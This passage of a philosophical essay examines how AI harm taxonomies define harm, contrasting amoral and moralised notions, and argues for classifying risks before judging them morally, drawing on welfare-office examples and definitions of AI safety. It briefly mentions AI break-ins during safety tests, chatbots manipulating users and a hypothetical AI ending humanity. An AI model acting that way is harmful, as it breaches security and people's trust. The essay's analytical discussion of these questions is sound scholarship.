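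| International AI Safety Report | Undefined; risk combines probability and severity of harm | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Malicious use, a moral description of the cause | Undefined |

### Risks that appear as harms

AIAAIC also examined how other taxonomies use the words "risk" and "harm", and concluded that companies and academics regularly confuse them. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) gives several examples. A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's paper on large-scale risks lists security breaches as a harm, next to monetary loss and damage to reputation. A Google DeepMind paper on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes AIAAIC's own taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

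Pownall, who founded AIAAIC, and Kanayama are clearly right about the fail-safes, because a missing safety mechanism is a hazard and nobody is worse off until something goes wrong. Their claim that a security breach is not inherently harmful is true on an amoral notion of harm. But if rights violations count as harms, a breach may be harmful in itself, as with the break-ins during safety tests. So the mix-up they see could be a disagreement about what harm is.

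Their own distinction between risks, which lie in the future, and harms, which have already occurred, is also too simple. A broken leg is the same kind of harm whether it happened last week or might happen next year. AIAAIC's annotators label a harm "potential" when reports on an incident suggest that it is reasonably likely to happen, and CSET's framework also covers harm that may occur.

Gipiškis and colleagues note that their "risk sources" correspond to the MIT team's "risks". Slattery and colleagues say that the MIT domains contain both hazards and harms, so "lack of transparency" appears in the same list as "environmental harm". This makes it harder to sort taxonomies by their notion of harm. We can ask whether pollution leaves people worse off or wrongs them, but the question doesn't apply to a model's opacity, which has not yet affected anyone.

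Pownall and Kanayama suspect that companies prefer to talk about risk because it makes the damage sound speculative and distracts from what their products have already done. This is plausible, but they cite no company that did so for that reason.

### Khan and Prithula's moral weights

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) draws on moral philosophy more than any other taxonomy does. It lists more than 66 kinds of "ethical harm" and relates them to eleven ethical theories. Its definition of ethical harm is amoral despite the name. The term covers "any adverse effect or damage inflicted upon individuals, groups, systems, or environments", whether intentional or not, and the harm can come from an action, an event or a condition, so a drought could cause it.

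Khan and Prithula divide their list of harms into two groups. "Exo-human" harms affect things outside the individual, namely the environment, technology, infrastructure, the economy, and society and politics. "Endo-human" harms affect a person's body, mind, reputation or identity, relationships, political and legal standing, and money or work. Khan and Prithula recommend using the list to check for harms that an assessor has missed. If a university uses AI to grade essays and place students in courses, a standard review would cover data quality, bias and security. The list adds students' loss of control over their education, the stress of unexplained judgements, and declining trust in the university's qualifications.

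The ethical theories come in after the definition. Khan and Prithula rate how directly each theory condemns each of the eleven categories of harm. The theories include utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on total well-being, and deontology, which judges them by whether they respect moral duties. The averages they report fit a scale on which direct condemnation scores 3, indirect 2, conditional 1 and neutrality 0. Ten theories condemn physical or medical harm directly and environmental ethics condemns it indirectly, which gives:

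(10 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 11 = 2.91

That is the highest average, and the lowest is 1.64, for digital and technological harm. Khan and Prithula report a statistically significant consensus in every category, "strong" in nine and "moderate" in two.

The significance test adds nothing to these averages. For physical harm the standard deviation is 0.30 and the test statistic is 32, which is what one gets by comparing the average with zero:

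2.91 / (0.30 / √11) ≈ 32

The average could not have been zero, because that would require all eleven theories to be neutral, and Khan and Prithula didn't rate any theory as neutral about any category. The theories were also chosen rather than randomly sampled. The ratings can still be useful as a summary of how Khan and Prithula read the theories, but a philosopher who read them differently would get different averages.

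The ratings don't make the definition a moralised one, because they apply to whole categories. Under some theories, bodily injury can be wrong in general while surgery is permissible. A patient's incision remains on the list as a bodily injury even if the operation is acceptable under every theory.

Khan and Prithula also use moral considerations to decide how finely to divide the list. They imagine removing each category in turn and ask whether the remaining categories could still express every morally important harm without losing part of its meaning. They say that every category proved necessary. But they also want the entries to be mutually exclusive, and political oppression appears in both halves of the list, so the division is less clean than they suggest.

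Khan and Prithula introduce moral weighting when they discuss severity, which they think depends on who the victim is, whether the harm is reversible and how long it lasts. Moral theories disagree about all three. Utilitarians give weight to harms that affect large populations or ecosystems, rights-based theories concentrate on individuals and protected groups, and followers of John Rawls give priority to the most disadvantaged. If someone clears a forest, a utilitarian will want to know whether it can grow back. A deontologist may object even if it can, because repairing the damage doesn't undo the breach of duty. Both would list the loss as a harm but weigh it differently. An assessor who used all eleven theories could get eleven severity scores for one event, and Khan and Prithula don't provide a rule for combining them.

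Khan and Prithula define some harms amorally and weight them morally, but other entries are moralised, among them "business ethics violations", "overuse of power" and "wrongful legal actions and due process failures". An assessor must decide that a legal action was wrongful before listing it, so in these entries the moral judgement comes before any weighting.

The taxonomies also extend harm beyond beings whose lives can go better or worse. Their possible victims include dead people, software, pipelines, democratic norms and shared methods of finding out the truth. On a prudential notion, damage to a pipeline harms only the people or animals affected, as with Feinberg's broken window. An assessor who records harm to both the pipeline and the people who depend on it may count the same loss twice.

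### Jebari and Greenberg's harm verbs

Joseph Jebari, a philosopher, and Ariel Greenberg, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, consider how a machine could recognise harm. Greenberg's *Deciding Machines* (2020) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. To obey that law, a robot would first have to know what a human being is and how one gets injured.

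In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) propose using the meanings of verbs to identify what a machine would need to know about harms. They focus on "thick harm verbs", such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". A thick concept, such as "cruel", both describes and evaluates, and they hold that these verbs convey both how a particular harm works and a normative evaluation of it. Analysts, who can use large language models to help, break down a verb's meaning into the objects, properties, mechanisms and circumstances that a machine would need to track. The results are meant to provide the basis for a harm ontology, a structured description of harms that engineers can turn into system requirements.

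Crushing, for example, involves a strong or heavy object pressing something softer against a surface with enough force to make the softer thing give way. A warehouse robot that tracked these features could stop when a worker's hand was between a pallet and a wall. It would also need to identify what was being pressed, because crushing grapes is a normal part of making wine.

The evaluation in these verbs need not be moral. "Poison" implies that something is bad for whoever swallows it, which is a prudential judgement. A mushroom can poison a hiker although nobody has done anything wrong. "Puncture" may not imply even that, since a doctor who punctures an abscess helps the patient. The method can therefore define harm amorally if analysts keep to physical verbs like these.

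An ontology built from verbs such as "cheat", "exploit" and "defraud" would be at least partly moralised. To recognise cheating, a machine would have to track rules, promises and what each party was entitled to expect. "Discriminate" would be especially awkward, because it can mean either telling things apart or treating people unjustly. Jebari and Greenberg's examples are all physical, but whether their method defines harm morally depends on which verbs the analysts choose.

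Their method identifies harms but does not weight them. In an earlier article, Greenberg and others treated the moral question separately. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) argue that healthcare robots should follow the medical principle of doing no harm. They take this principle to prohibit directly causing harm more strictly than letting it happen. They see detecting harms as a technical challenge, but designers must also decide which harms a robot has to avoid and how far its responsibility extends.

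### Four cases

The following cases show where the lists agree in practice:

- **Fair layoff.** The employee from the opening example loses her job after an accurate and fair automated review.
- **Costless biased rejection.** A hiring system rejects an applicant because of her ethnic group. She never wanted the job and loses nothing.
- **Justified injury.** A self-driving car brakes hard for a child who has run into the road. The child is unhurt, but a passenger breaks her wrist.
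- **Unforeseeable accident.** A delivery robot misreads an extremely rare pattern of light and knocks a man over, breaking his hip. No reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

The table shows where each case fits most naturally. It omits the International AI Safety Report because its three categories are too broad to settle individual cases.

| List | Fair layoff | Costless biased rejection | Justified injury | Unforeseeable accident |
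|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Yes, as lost earnings | Yes under "discrimination", no under the general definition | Yes, as bodily injury | Yes, as bodily injury |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Yes, as a loss to a person | Only if unfairness is "value damage" | Yes | Yes |
| Shelby and colleagues | Yes under the general definition | Only if the rejection is a bad experience for her | Yes | Yes |
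| Slattery and colleagues | No clear place | Yes, as unfair discrimination | No clear place | Yes, as a lack of robustness |
| CSET | Yes, if the user tracks lost income | Yes, if the user tracks bias | Yes, as tangible harm | Yes, as tangible harm |
| EU AI Act | Yes, as economic harm | As a breach of rights, not clearly as harm | Yes, as physical harm | Yes, as physical harm |
| NIST framework | Yes, as lost economic opportunity | Yes, as discrimination | Yes, as harm to physical safety | Yes, as harm to physical safety |
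| Khan and Prithula | Yes, as job loss | Yes, as algorithmic discrimination | Yes, as bodily injury | Yes, as bodily injury |

Nearly every list covers the broken wrist, even though the car did the right thing, and all of them cover the broken hip, even though nobody was at fault. Neither injury would count as a harm under the wrongful-setback definition. So for injuries, the lists use an amoral notion of harm in practice, whether or not they state one.

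The exceptions are in the MIT repository, and its definition of risk does not explain them, since a broken wrist is certainly an unfortunate occurrence. The injury is hard to place because the repository sorts risks largely by what goes wrong with AI or in its use, and in this case the system worked. The layoff is also hard to place because the subdomain on employment concerns automated jobs, worse working conditions and rising inequality. AIAAIC has a comparable gap. Its "job loss" entry covers people whose jobs a technology takes over, but the firm's software only helped to choose whom to dismiss, so an annotator would have to record the employee's lost earnings instead.

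The rejected applicant is the hardest case to classify. AIAAIC's definition of harm requires damage, and she has suffered none, yet its entry for discrimination describes her case exactly. Annotators will therefore include her if they start from the entries but not if they start from the definition. Khan and Prithula's list has the same problem, because it places algorithmic discrimination against individuals under "financial or occupational harm", and she has lost neither money nor a job she wanted. The EU AI Act avoids the conflict by treating rights violations as a concern in addition to harm.

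Between them, the entries in most of these lists cover people who are worse off and people whom someone has wronged. This notion is much broader than Feinberg's overlap, which requires both. It makes a list less likely to miss something important, but it also makes severity harder to score. An assessor can estimate how much a broken wrist will affect the passenger's life, but the applicant has no loss to estimate, so her severity score would have to measure how seriously the company wronged her.

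## Should risks be classified before they are judged morally?

An assessor can avoid mixing losses and wrongs in one score by assessing them in two stages. In the first, she lists whom a system could make worse off, in what way, how badly and how likely this is. This stage uses an amoral notion of harm, so an outcome doesn't have to be wrong to go on the list. In the second stage, she asks which of these outcomes would be wrong, which are permissible, and what anyone owes the people affected.

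Suppose a welfare office's fraud-detection software flags 500 benefit claimants, and the office stops their payments for six weeks while it investigates. It finds that 200 were committing fraud and 300 were not. In the first stage, the assessor records that all 500 lost six weeks' income and that some fell behind on their rent. In the second, she asks whether the office may stop payments before hearing from a claimant, whether it owes the 300 compensation, and whether the 200 have any grounds for complaint.

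*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) suggests organising the first stage with a method from research on natural disasters. It splits a risk into the hazard, the exposure (who or what the hazard could reach) and the vulnerability of those it reaches. If any of these is missing, there is no risk. At the welfare office, the hazard is a flag that stops someone's payments, the exposure is 10,000 claimants, and the most vulnerable are those without savings. More accurate software would reduce the hazard, checking fewer claims would reduce the exposure, and emergency loans would reduce the vulnerability. An assessor can work all this out without deciding whether the office treats anyone unfairly.

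### Reasons for classifying first

People who disagree about morality can use the same list of risks if the list leaves out moral judgement. One assessor may think that people who commit fraud forfeit their benefits, while another thinks the state should never leave anyone without money for food. Both can record that 500 people lost income. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about physical harm. Nearly everyone agrees that it is undesirable, which makes it a "politically neutral focal point" for safety regulation. People agree more readily about a broken leg than about lost privacy, so this advantage shrinks as a list extends beyond physical injury.

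The list also covers accidents. If a power cut wipes the office's records and 50 people do not receive a payment, they are as short of money as if a clerk had cheated them.

Classifying risks before judging them also keeps justified harms visible. Suppose the office decides that it was right to stop paying the 200 fraudsters, and concludes that they suffered no harm. Its records will then show only 300 people affected, and readers won't learn that some of the 200 had children who went without meals.

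I think the strongest reason to classify risks first is that whether an action is wrong often depends on how much harm it does or risks. Stopping payments for six weeks is much harder to justify if people lose their homes than if they are slightly inconvenienced. Someone who made the moral judgement first would do so without knowing how serious the harm or risk was.

### Risk assessment and risk management

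American regulators adopted a similar division of labour in the 1980s. In 1983, after years of dispute about how agencies decided which chemicals to restrict as causes of cancer, the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report described risk assessment as four steps: finding out whether a substance can cause a particular harm, how the effect varies with the dose, how much of the substance reaches people, and how large the resulting risk is. Risk management came afterwards, when officials weighed the assessment against costs and other social and political considerations and chose what to do.

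The council wanted agencies to keep the two activities distinct, so that a wish to ban or permit a chemical would not influence estimates of its dangers. But it advised against moving them into separate organisations. It also accepted that assessors must make some choices that the science doesn't settle, such as how to infer the effects of small doses on people from the effects of large doses on rats. It recommended that agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance.

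Safety engineers still follow much the same order. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a typical process in which hazards are identified and assessed before an acceptable level of risk is set. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows general standards that start with a planning step, in which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

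People often decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone has listed the risks. This is compatible with the two-stage proposal, because a limit on deaths doesn't affect what counts as a death. Setting the limit early also makes it harder for a company to choose one that its product happens to meet. The proposal does rule out letting judgements about acceptability determine which risks are listed.

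Planning can still affect the list because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, it determines which kinds of impact an organisation emphasises and which people it consults. If the welfare office plans to study only errors in the software, its assessor may never ask about rent.

### Values in the first stage

Some philosophers of science argue that no one can assess risks without making value judgements. If they are right, risks cannot be classified neutrally before they are judged morally, because assessors rely on values when they choose whose interests to consider, compare severities and decide how much evidence is enough.

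The welfare office's assessor could consider only claimants, or also their children, their landlords, and the taxpayers who lose money to fraud. She could try to include everyone who might end up worse off, but she has limited time. Ziosi and colleagues mention a standard that lists drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the people to consider for self-driving cars. Even that list leaves people out. If the assessor omits landlords because she thinks their losses matter less, she has made a moral judgement, and she can help readers who disagree only by telling them about the omission.

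Severity also involves values. In his encyclopaedia entry *Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that when we say someone who treads on a landmine risks losing a leg, we are stating a fact about landmines and also judging that losing a leg is bad. People overlook the value judgement because nobody disputes it.

They are more likely to notice when a scale compares different kinds of loss. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated how severe 24 AI risks could become. They used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If these thresholds marked equally bad outcomes, the implied price of a life would be:

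$100 billion / 1 million deaths = $100,000 per death

US government agencies generally value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The top category has no upper limit, so the scale doesn't strictly equate the outcomes, but anyone who ranks risks by these scores alone will treat the two outcomes as equal. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued, though different thresholds could change that count.

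The objection about evidence comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued that no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want to be much surer that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

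Suppose that 12 of the 300 people whom the software wrongly flagged lost their homes within a year, compared with 6 of 300 similar claimants whom it didn't flag. The difference is 2 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 4.7, so it could be due to chance. An assessor who requires conventional statistical significance will leave eviction off the list, but one who thinks it much worse to miss a risk of eviction than to raise a false alarm will include it.

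The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide how to act on them. The assessor could follow this advice by reporting the 2-point difference and its interval without saying whether the software causes evictions. Rudner had anticipated this answer and objected that scientists who report a probability still have to accept that it is correct.

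Heather Douglas raised a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which ones showed malignant tumours. A pathologist who is more worried about missing a cancer than about a false alarm has reason to count the borderline slides as malignant. The welfare office has borderline cases too, such as a tenant who moves out after a threatening letter but before any court order. Somebody has to decide whether to count him as evicted before the assessor can report a figure.

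In her later work, Douglas argued that values can legitimately affect how much evidence someone demands, but cannot take the place of evidence. So the assessor may count borderline evictions because missing them would be serious, but not because she dislikes the software.

### How far prudential values go

Some of the values in the first stage are prudential, and an amoral notion of harm can include them. The assessor can judge that eviction is worse for a claimant than a week of worry without asking whether the claimant committed fraud. This answers Hansson's point about the landmine, because the two-stage proposal requires the first stage to exclude moral verdicts but not all values.

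Prudential values can rank outcomes for one person, but they don't tell us how to weigh one person's loss against another's. To decide whether it is worse for one family to lose its home or for 5,000 people to each spend an extra hour on the phone, utilitarians would add up the losses. Others think that no number of lost hours could outweigh an eviction. This is a moral disagreement, and an assessor who reports one total for the whole population has taken a side in it. She can avoid this by reporting how many people suffer each kind of loss and how bad it is for each of them, and leaving any adding up to the second stage.

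Standards of evidence are also partly moral, because different mistakes affect different people. If the assessor wrongly leaves eviction off the list, claimants suffer, whereas if she wrongly includes it, the office may spend money on a problem that doesn't exist. Setting the standard therefore involves deciding who should bear more of the risk of error.

So the first stage involves some moral judgements, even when harm is defined amorally. These judgements concern how widely to look and how cautious to be, not whether a particular loss is deserved or unjust. As with a choice of baseline, someone who disagrees with them can still understand the resulting entries and redo the work on other assumptions. This makes it useful to separate the two stages, even though the first is less neutral than some defenders of risk assessment have hoped.

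### Are "safe" and "harm" thick concepts?

In *The Concepts of Risk and Safety* (2012), the philosopher Niklas Möller argued that risk and safety are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" does. This would matter little if people could always separate a neutral description from the evaluation, because assessors could then apply the description in the first stage and add the evaluation in the second.

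Some philosophers deny that classification can be separated from moral judgement. They argue that cruel acts share no feature that can be identified without understanding what is bad about cruelty, so a person who lacked that understanding could not tell which new acts were cruel. Some entries in AI taxonomies seem to be similar. A chatbot that manipulates its users may use the same techniques as one that merely persuades them, and it is hard to tell the two apart without a view about how one ought to influence people. If the same is true of "harm", nobody can draw up a list of harms before making moral judgements.

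The argument is convincing when applied to the word "safe". Habli's definition of "safe" depends on the word "unacceptable", and Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, say that deciding what is acceptable involves value judgements for which there is no universal standard. Calling the office's software safe is therefore a value judgement, which belongs in the second stage.

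The word "harm" can express a purely prudential evaluation, as "poison" does. To recognise new kinds of harm, an assessor has to understand what makes a life go better or worse, but she doesn't have to know who is in the wrong. Someone who thinks fraudsters deserve to be poor still recognises that poverty is bad for them, since otherwise he could hardly regard it as a punishment.

Words such as "manipulate" and "exploit" are better left to the second stage, when risks are judged morally. In the first, the assessor can record what happened to people, such as losing their savings or coming to believe something false about their health. This works unless the manipulation had no bad effects, in which case it was at most a harmless wrong.

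Describing effects in plain terms also helps when the meanings of words change, because "lost sleep for a month" will be easier to compare across decades than "unsafe". Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has undergone what the psychologist Nick Haslam calls concept creep, spreading to new kinds of problem, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental well-being. "Bullying" changed in a similar way. In the 1970s it meant repeated, intentional aggression among children against someone less powerful, and it now includes adults who exclude a colleague. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change in "safety" is for the better.

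### Do people judge harm separately from wrong?

Even if harm and wrong are separate concepts, several psychological experiments suggest that people often don't keep them apart when they make judgements.

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) asked people to read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some participants read that he had made an honest mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants who read the intentional version thought the loss did more harm. The effect also appeared when participants gave estimates in dollars, and it persisted when Ames and Fiske paid them to be accurate.

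Moral judgments can also shift people's estimates of how likely harm is. *No Child Left Alone* (Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, 2016) reports six studies in which participants read about a parent who left a child alone, then rated how much danger the child was in. The parent's reason for being away varied, and included an accident, work and meeting a lover. Participants saw more danger when the reason was less morally acceptable, although the reason made no obvious difference to what could happen to the child.

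In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) found across five studies that people tended to perceive victims and suffering in acts they considered wrong but that apparently hurt nobody. They concluded that this happens automatically and is not just an excuse invented afterwards.

These experiments are evidence against assuming that an assessor who knows who was to blame will estimate the harm as if she didn't know. However, the participants were not trained assessors working with definitions. The experiments also don't show that the two concepts are the same, because Ames and Fiske could describe their result as an error only because the employees' loss was the same in both stories.

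One remedy is to hide the cause of a harm from the people who score its severity. They could read that 300 claimants lost six weeks' income without learning whether the cause was a power cut, a careless contractor or a malicious clerk. The people who estimate likelihood would sometimes need to know the cause, because a malicious clerk may deliberately repeat the harm.

MIT asked its experts to rate vulnerability separately from responsibility. Vulnerability covered how exposed a group is to AI and how much it would suffer. Responsibility included obligation, or how far someone should take the lead in dealing with a risk. The experts rated AI users and the public as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies as most responsible. They could evidently answer the two questions differently, but we can't tell from this whether their views about responsibility influenced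 their estimates of harm.

### Where AI researchers put the moral judgement

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They prefer this to two narrower definitions, one limiting the field to catastrophes caused by future systems and the other treating it as a branch of safety engineering. They think both exclude useful work for no good reason. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions both because of what was in their training data, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

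Some argue that a field that classified risks before judging them morally would reduce harm most effectively, because it would choose projects solely by how much harm they were likely to prevent. This is close to true by definition, and it assumes that researchers can compare a small reduction in bias with a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. These comparisons involve weighing losses to different people, so they depend on moral judgements that the definition of harm leaves out.

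Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their definition leaves out questions about power and legitimacy, and about what justice requires for people whom AI has already harmed, because these are not naturally questions about reducing harm. They add in a footnote that work on AI safety assumes that the outcomes it tries to prevent are harmful and that one can measure whether they occur. Work that challenges these assumptions often falls outside the field. At the welfare office, someone might ask what entitles a private contractor's software to decide whose payments stop, and that question would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

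Their definition also depends on a notion of harm that they don't define. They count bias and representational harm as harms. To justify that, they would need to show that these leave somebody worse off, if the notion is amoral, or appeal to a view about justice, if it is moralised. Readers with different notions of harm could therefore disagree about what the field includes.

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) distinguishes safe AI from moral AI. A safe system doesn't "unduly" harm or endanger people, while a morally aligned one follows rules that have a good claim to being moral. An abusive chatbot may be safe if only a few researchers can talk to it and they don't mind its insults. A system that faithfully follows a moral theory may be unsafe if the theory requires sacrificing many human test subjects for the greater good.

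D'Alessandro would put safety first when the risk of catastrophe is great enough, because extinction is irreversible and we can't be certain that a system's moral principles are correct or that it applies them properly. He also thinks people could have good reasons to resist an AI that was morally in the right. For example, even if there are no objective moral truths, we have prudential reasons to protect humanity's future.

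This argument depends on an amoral notion of harm. If only wrongful setbacks were harms, an AI that was morally justified in ending humanity would harm nobody by doing so, and safety and morality would not conflict. D'Alessandro's account is less useful for the welfare office, because he considers only extreme harms and leaves open what makes a smaller harm "undue".

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, also separates safety from ethics, but defines safety as robustness against harmful malfunctions. In one of his examples, terrorists use an AI agent to attack critical infrastructure. The agent never malfunctions, so it may be perfectly safe, though its actions are plainly unethical. Baum declines to require that a safe system have permissible goals, because safety would then depend on moral standards. Yet he counts rights violations and discrimination as harms, which seems to make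 safety depend on moral standards after all, unless the law determines what counts as a rights violation or discrimination. His definition is also too narrow for classifying risks before judging them morally, since a list that covered only malfunctions would omit the people the terrorists meant to hurt.

Others treat safety as part of ethics. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, place it under the principle that a system should do no unjustified harm. Their other main principles concern justice, benefits and respect for human autonomy. They consider the use of a system ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object. Judging this requires knowing what the system might do to each of them, so this approach also requires a list of harms before the moral judgement can be made.

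| Work | Definition | Where a moral judgement may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI | In deciding what counts as harm, which they leave undefined |
| Habli | Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm | "Unacceptable" |
| D’Alessandro | A safe system doesn't unduly harm or endanger people | "Unduly" |
| Baum | Safety is robustness against harmful malfunctions | In "harmful", which covers rights violations |
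| Porter and colleagues | Safety is part of doing no unjustified harm | "Unjustified" |

Habli, D'Alessandro, and Porter and colleagues disagree about whether safety belongs to ethics, but their definitions have the same structure. Each refers to harm and adds a word that requires a judgement about that harm. The added word would be redundant or nearly so if harm were wrongful by definition.

### What if the second stage never comes?

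If harms are listed before they are judged morally, an organisation might work only from the list, fix what is easy to measure and never ask what it owes anyone. *AI Safety* (2024) warns that a shallow notion of safety could normalise structural harm, and that companies might use the label "safe AI" for racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing or software that keeps gig workers' pay low. These examples don't count against amoral lists themselves, because people whom the police wrongly target and workers on low pay are worse off and so belong on such a list.

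Rights are especially easy to neglect in this way. Ziosi and colleagues report that discrimination and other human rights violations are hard to express as clear estimates or to combine with economic or physical harms in an overall judgement. They also note that AI companies tend to base decisions on capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. A test of a model's capabilities may provide little evidence about whether a welfare office will use it fairly.

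The way researchers sort problems can have a similar effect. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI research treats race, classifies work on social bias in language models as "ethics" unless it mainly concerns the safety of the most advanced systems. The study acknowledges that this rule makes its finding that race research falls under ethics "partly true by construction". An organisation that used the same rule and sent only "safety" risks to its board would be making an important moral decision, though it would look like routine classification.

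### Should designers avoid wrongs first?

Diberardino and colleagues want the moral judgement to come early. When designers can't protect every interest, they should first avoid wrongful harms, and then systematic harms they can adequately foresee. If they can reasonably expect a system to wrong people, they should not build it. This timing is sensible, because if a welfare office buys the software before asking whether it may stop payments without a hearing, it will be under pressure to answer yes.

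The rule still depends on some prior classification, since designers can't prioritise wrongful harms without knowing which harms to expect. Diberardino and colleagues themselves say that a designer of medical systems may wrong patients by not making every attempt to minimise reasonable harm to them. The designer has to identify that harm before applying this standard.

The rule is too simple for setting priorities. Suppose the office can make only one improvement. It could remove a mildly insulting phrase from its software's letters to one ethnic group, or shorten its investigations, which would spare 300 innocent people several weeks without income. Assume that the investigations are lawful and fair, and that the office repays everyone afterwards. The phrase is a wrongful harm and the delay is not, so the rule favours changing the letters. Most people would probably choose the shorter investigations.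 Diberardino and colleagues could reply that it would be wrong to leave 300 people without money when the office could easily help them. But then both options would prevent a wrong, and the rule would no longer determine which to choose.

They are more persuasive about context. Software may flag claimants partly by postcode, for example, and postcode may be closely related to race because of past segregation. If an assessor records only that 500 people lost income, nobody can tell whether this was discrimination. The first stage should therefore include facts about how the system treats people, such as which information it uses and how often it flags each group. Recording these facts doesn't require a moral verdict, but a later verdict may depend on them.

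The second stage also has to examine cases that are not on the list. Suppose the software flags 40 more people solely because of their ethnicity, and an investigator clears them within minutes. Their payments continue and they never learn that they were flagged. Like the applicant whom a biased hiring system rejected for a job she didn't want, they have suffered no loss, so an amoral list leaves them out. To find this discrimination, the assessor would have to examine how the office treats all 10,000 claimants, including those it leaves no worse off.

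## Can trivial harms be left out without a moral judgement?

An amoral list of harms omits discrimination that leaves its victims no worse off, but it includes many things that few people would call harms. Suppose a chatbot misreads a question and the user has to type it again. She is irritated for ten seconds, then forgets about it. If the irritation lowers her well-being from 80 to 79.99, the counterfactual comparative account implies that the chatbot harmed her by 0.01. An account that compares her with her earlier self gives the same result. Neither account sets a minimum size for a harm, so a taxonomy based on either must include her irritation as well as serious injuries such as lost limbs.

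A philosopher can accept that trivial harms count as harms, as Rabenberg does when he says that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a slight harm. Counting them is less attractive to anyone who maintains a database, since chatbots irritate a great many people every day. Its editors could exclude trivial harms from the definition, include them with very low severity scores, or include them and let someone dismiss them when evaluating the risks.

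### Three places to draw the line

Suppose the same chatbot insults a second user, who is upset for the evening, and worsens a third user's depression over months of conversation. The table shows how each case is classified, assuming that a definition with a threshold counts only diagnosable conditions.

| | Ten seconds' irritation | An upset evening | Deeper depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold in the definition** | No harm | No harm | Harm |
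| **Severity scale, no threshold** | Harm, score near zero | Harm, low score | Harm, high score |
| **Cut at risk evaluation** | Harm, almost certainly acceptable | Harm, acceptable or not depending on how common and avoidable it is | Harm, acceptable only if very rare, if at all |

A threshold in the definition keeps the list short, but if the editors later decide that they set it too high, they will have no record of the cases it excluded, such as an evening spent upset.

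A severity scale keeps that information, though the result depends on where the scale starts. Suppose each user has a 1 in 5 chance of the irritation and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the depression, and that their severities are 0.01 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The usual formula for risk gives:

irritation: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

depression: 0.00001 × 40 = 0.0004

The risk of irritation is five times as large as the risk of depression. This may be reasonable when one person bears both risks, since people cross busy roads to save a minute's walk. But many assessors use a scale from 1 to 5, on which the irritation would score 1 and the depression perhaps 4. The risks are then 0.2 and 0.00004, which makes the risk of irritation 5,000 times as large. These scores imply that a moment's irritation is a quarter as bad as a serious depression, so a scale without a threshold needs a bottom score close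 to zero.

Excluding trivial harms during risk evaluation avoids both problems but makes the list longer. It also requires someone to judge which risks are acceptable, and that judgement is partly moral.

### Feinberg's hurts and offences

Feinberg put a threshold in the definition of harm. Diberardino and colleagues explain that he classed some unpleasant experiences as "hurts" and "offenses", which are "unhappy but not necessarily harmful". Such an experience becomes a harm only when it is "sufficient to impede an interest". The irritated user has suffered a hurt, while the third user's depression is a harm if it stops her from working or seeing her friends. The insulted user's case is less clear and may depend on whether he could do his job the next day.

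This test looks prudential. Applying it requires knowing what a person has a stake in and whether the experience got in the way of that, but not whether anyone behaved badly. A migraine can impede someone's interests whether it comes from a badly designed screen or from the weather.

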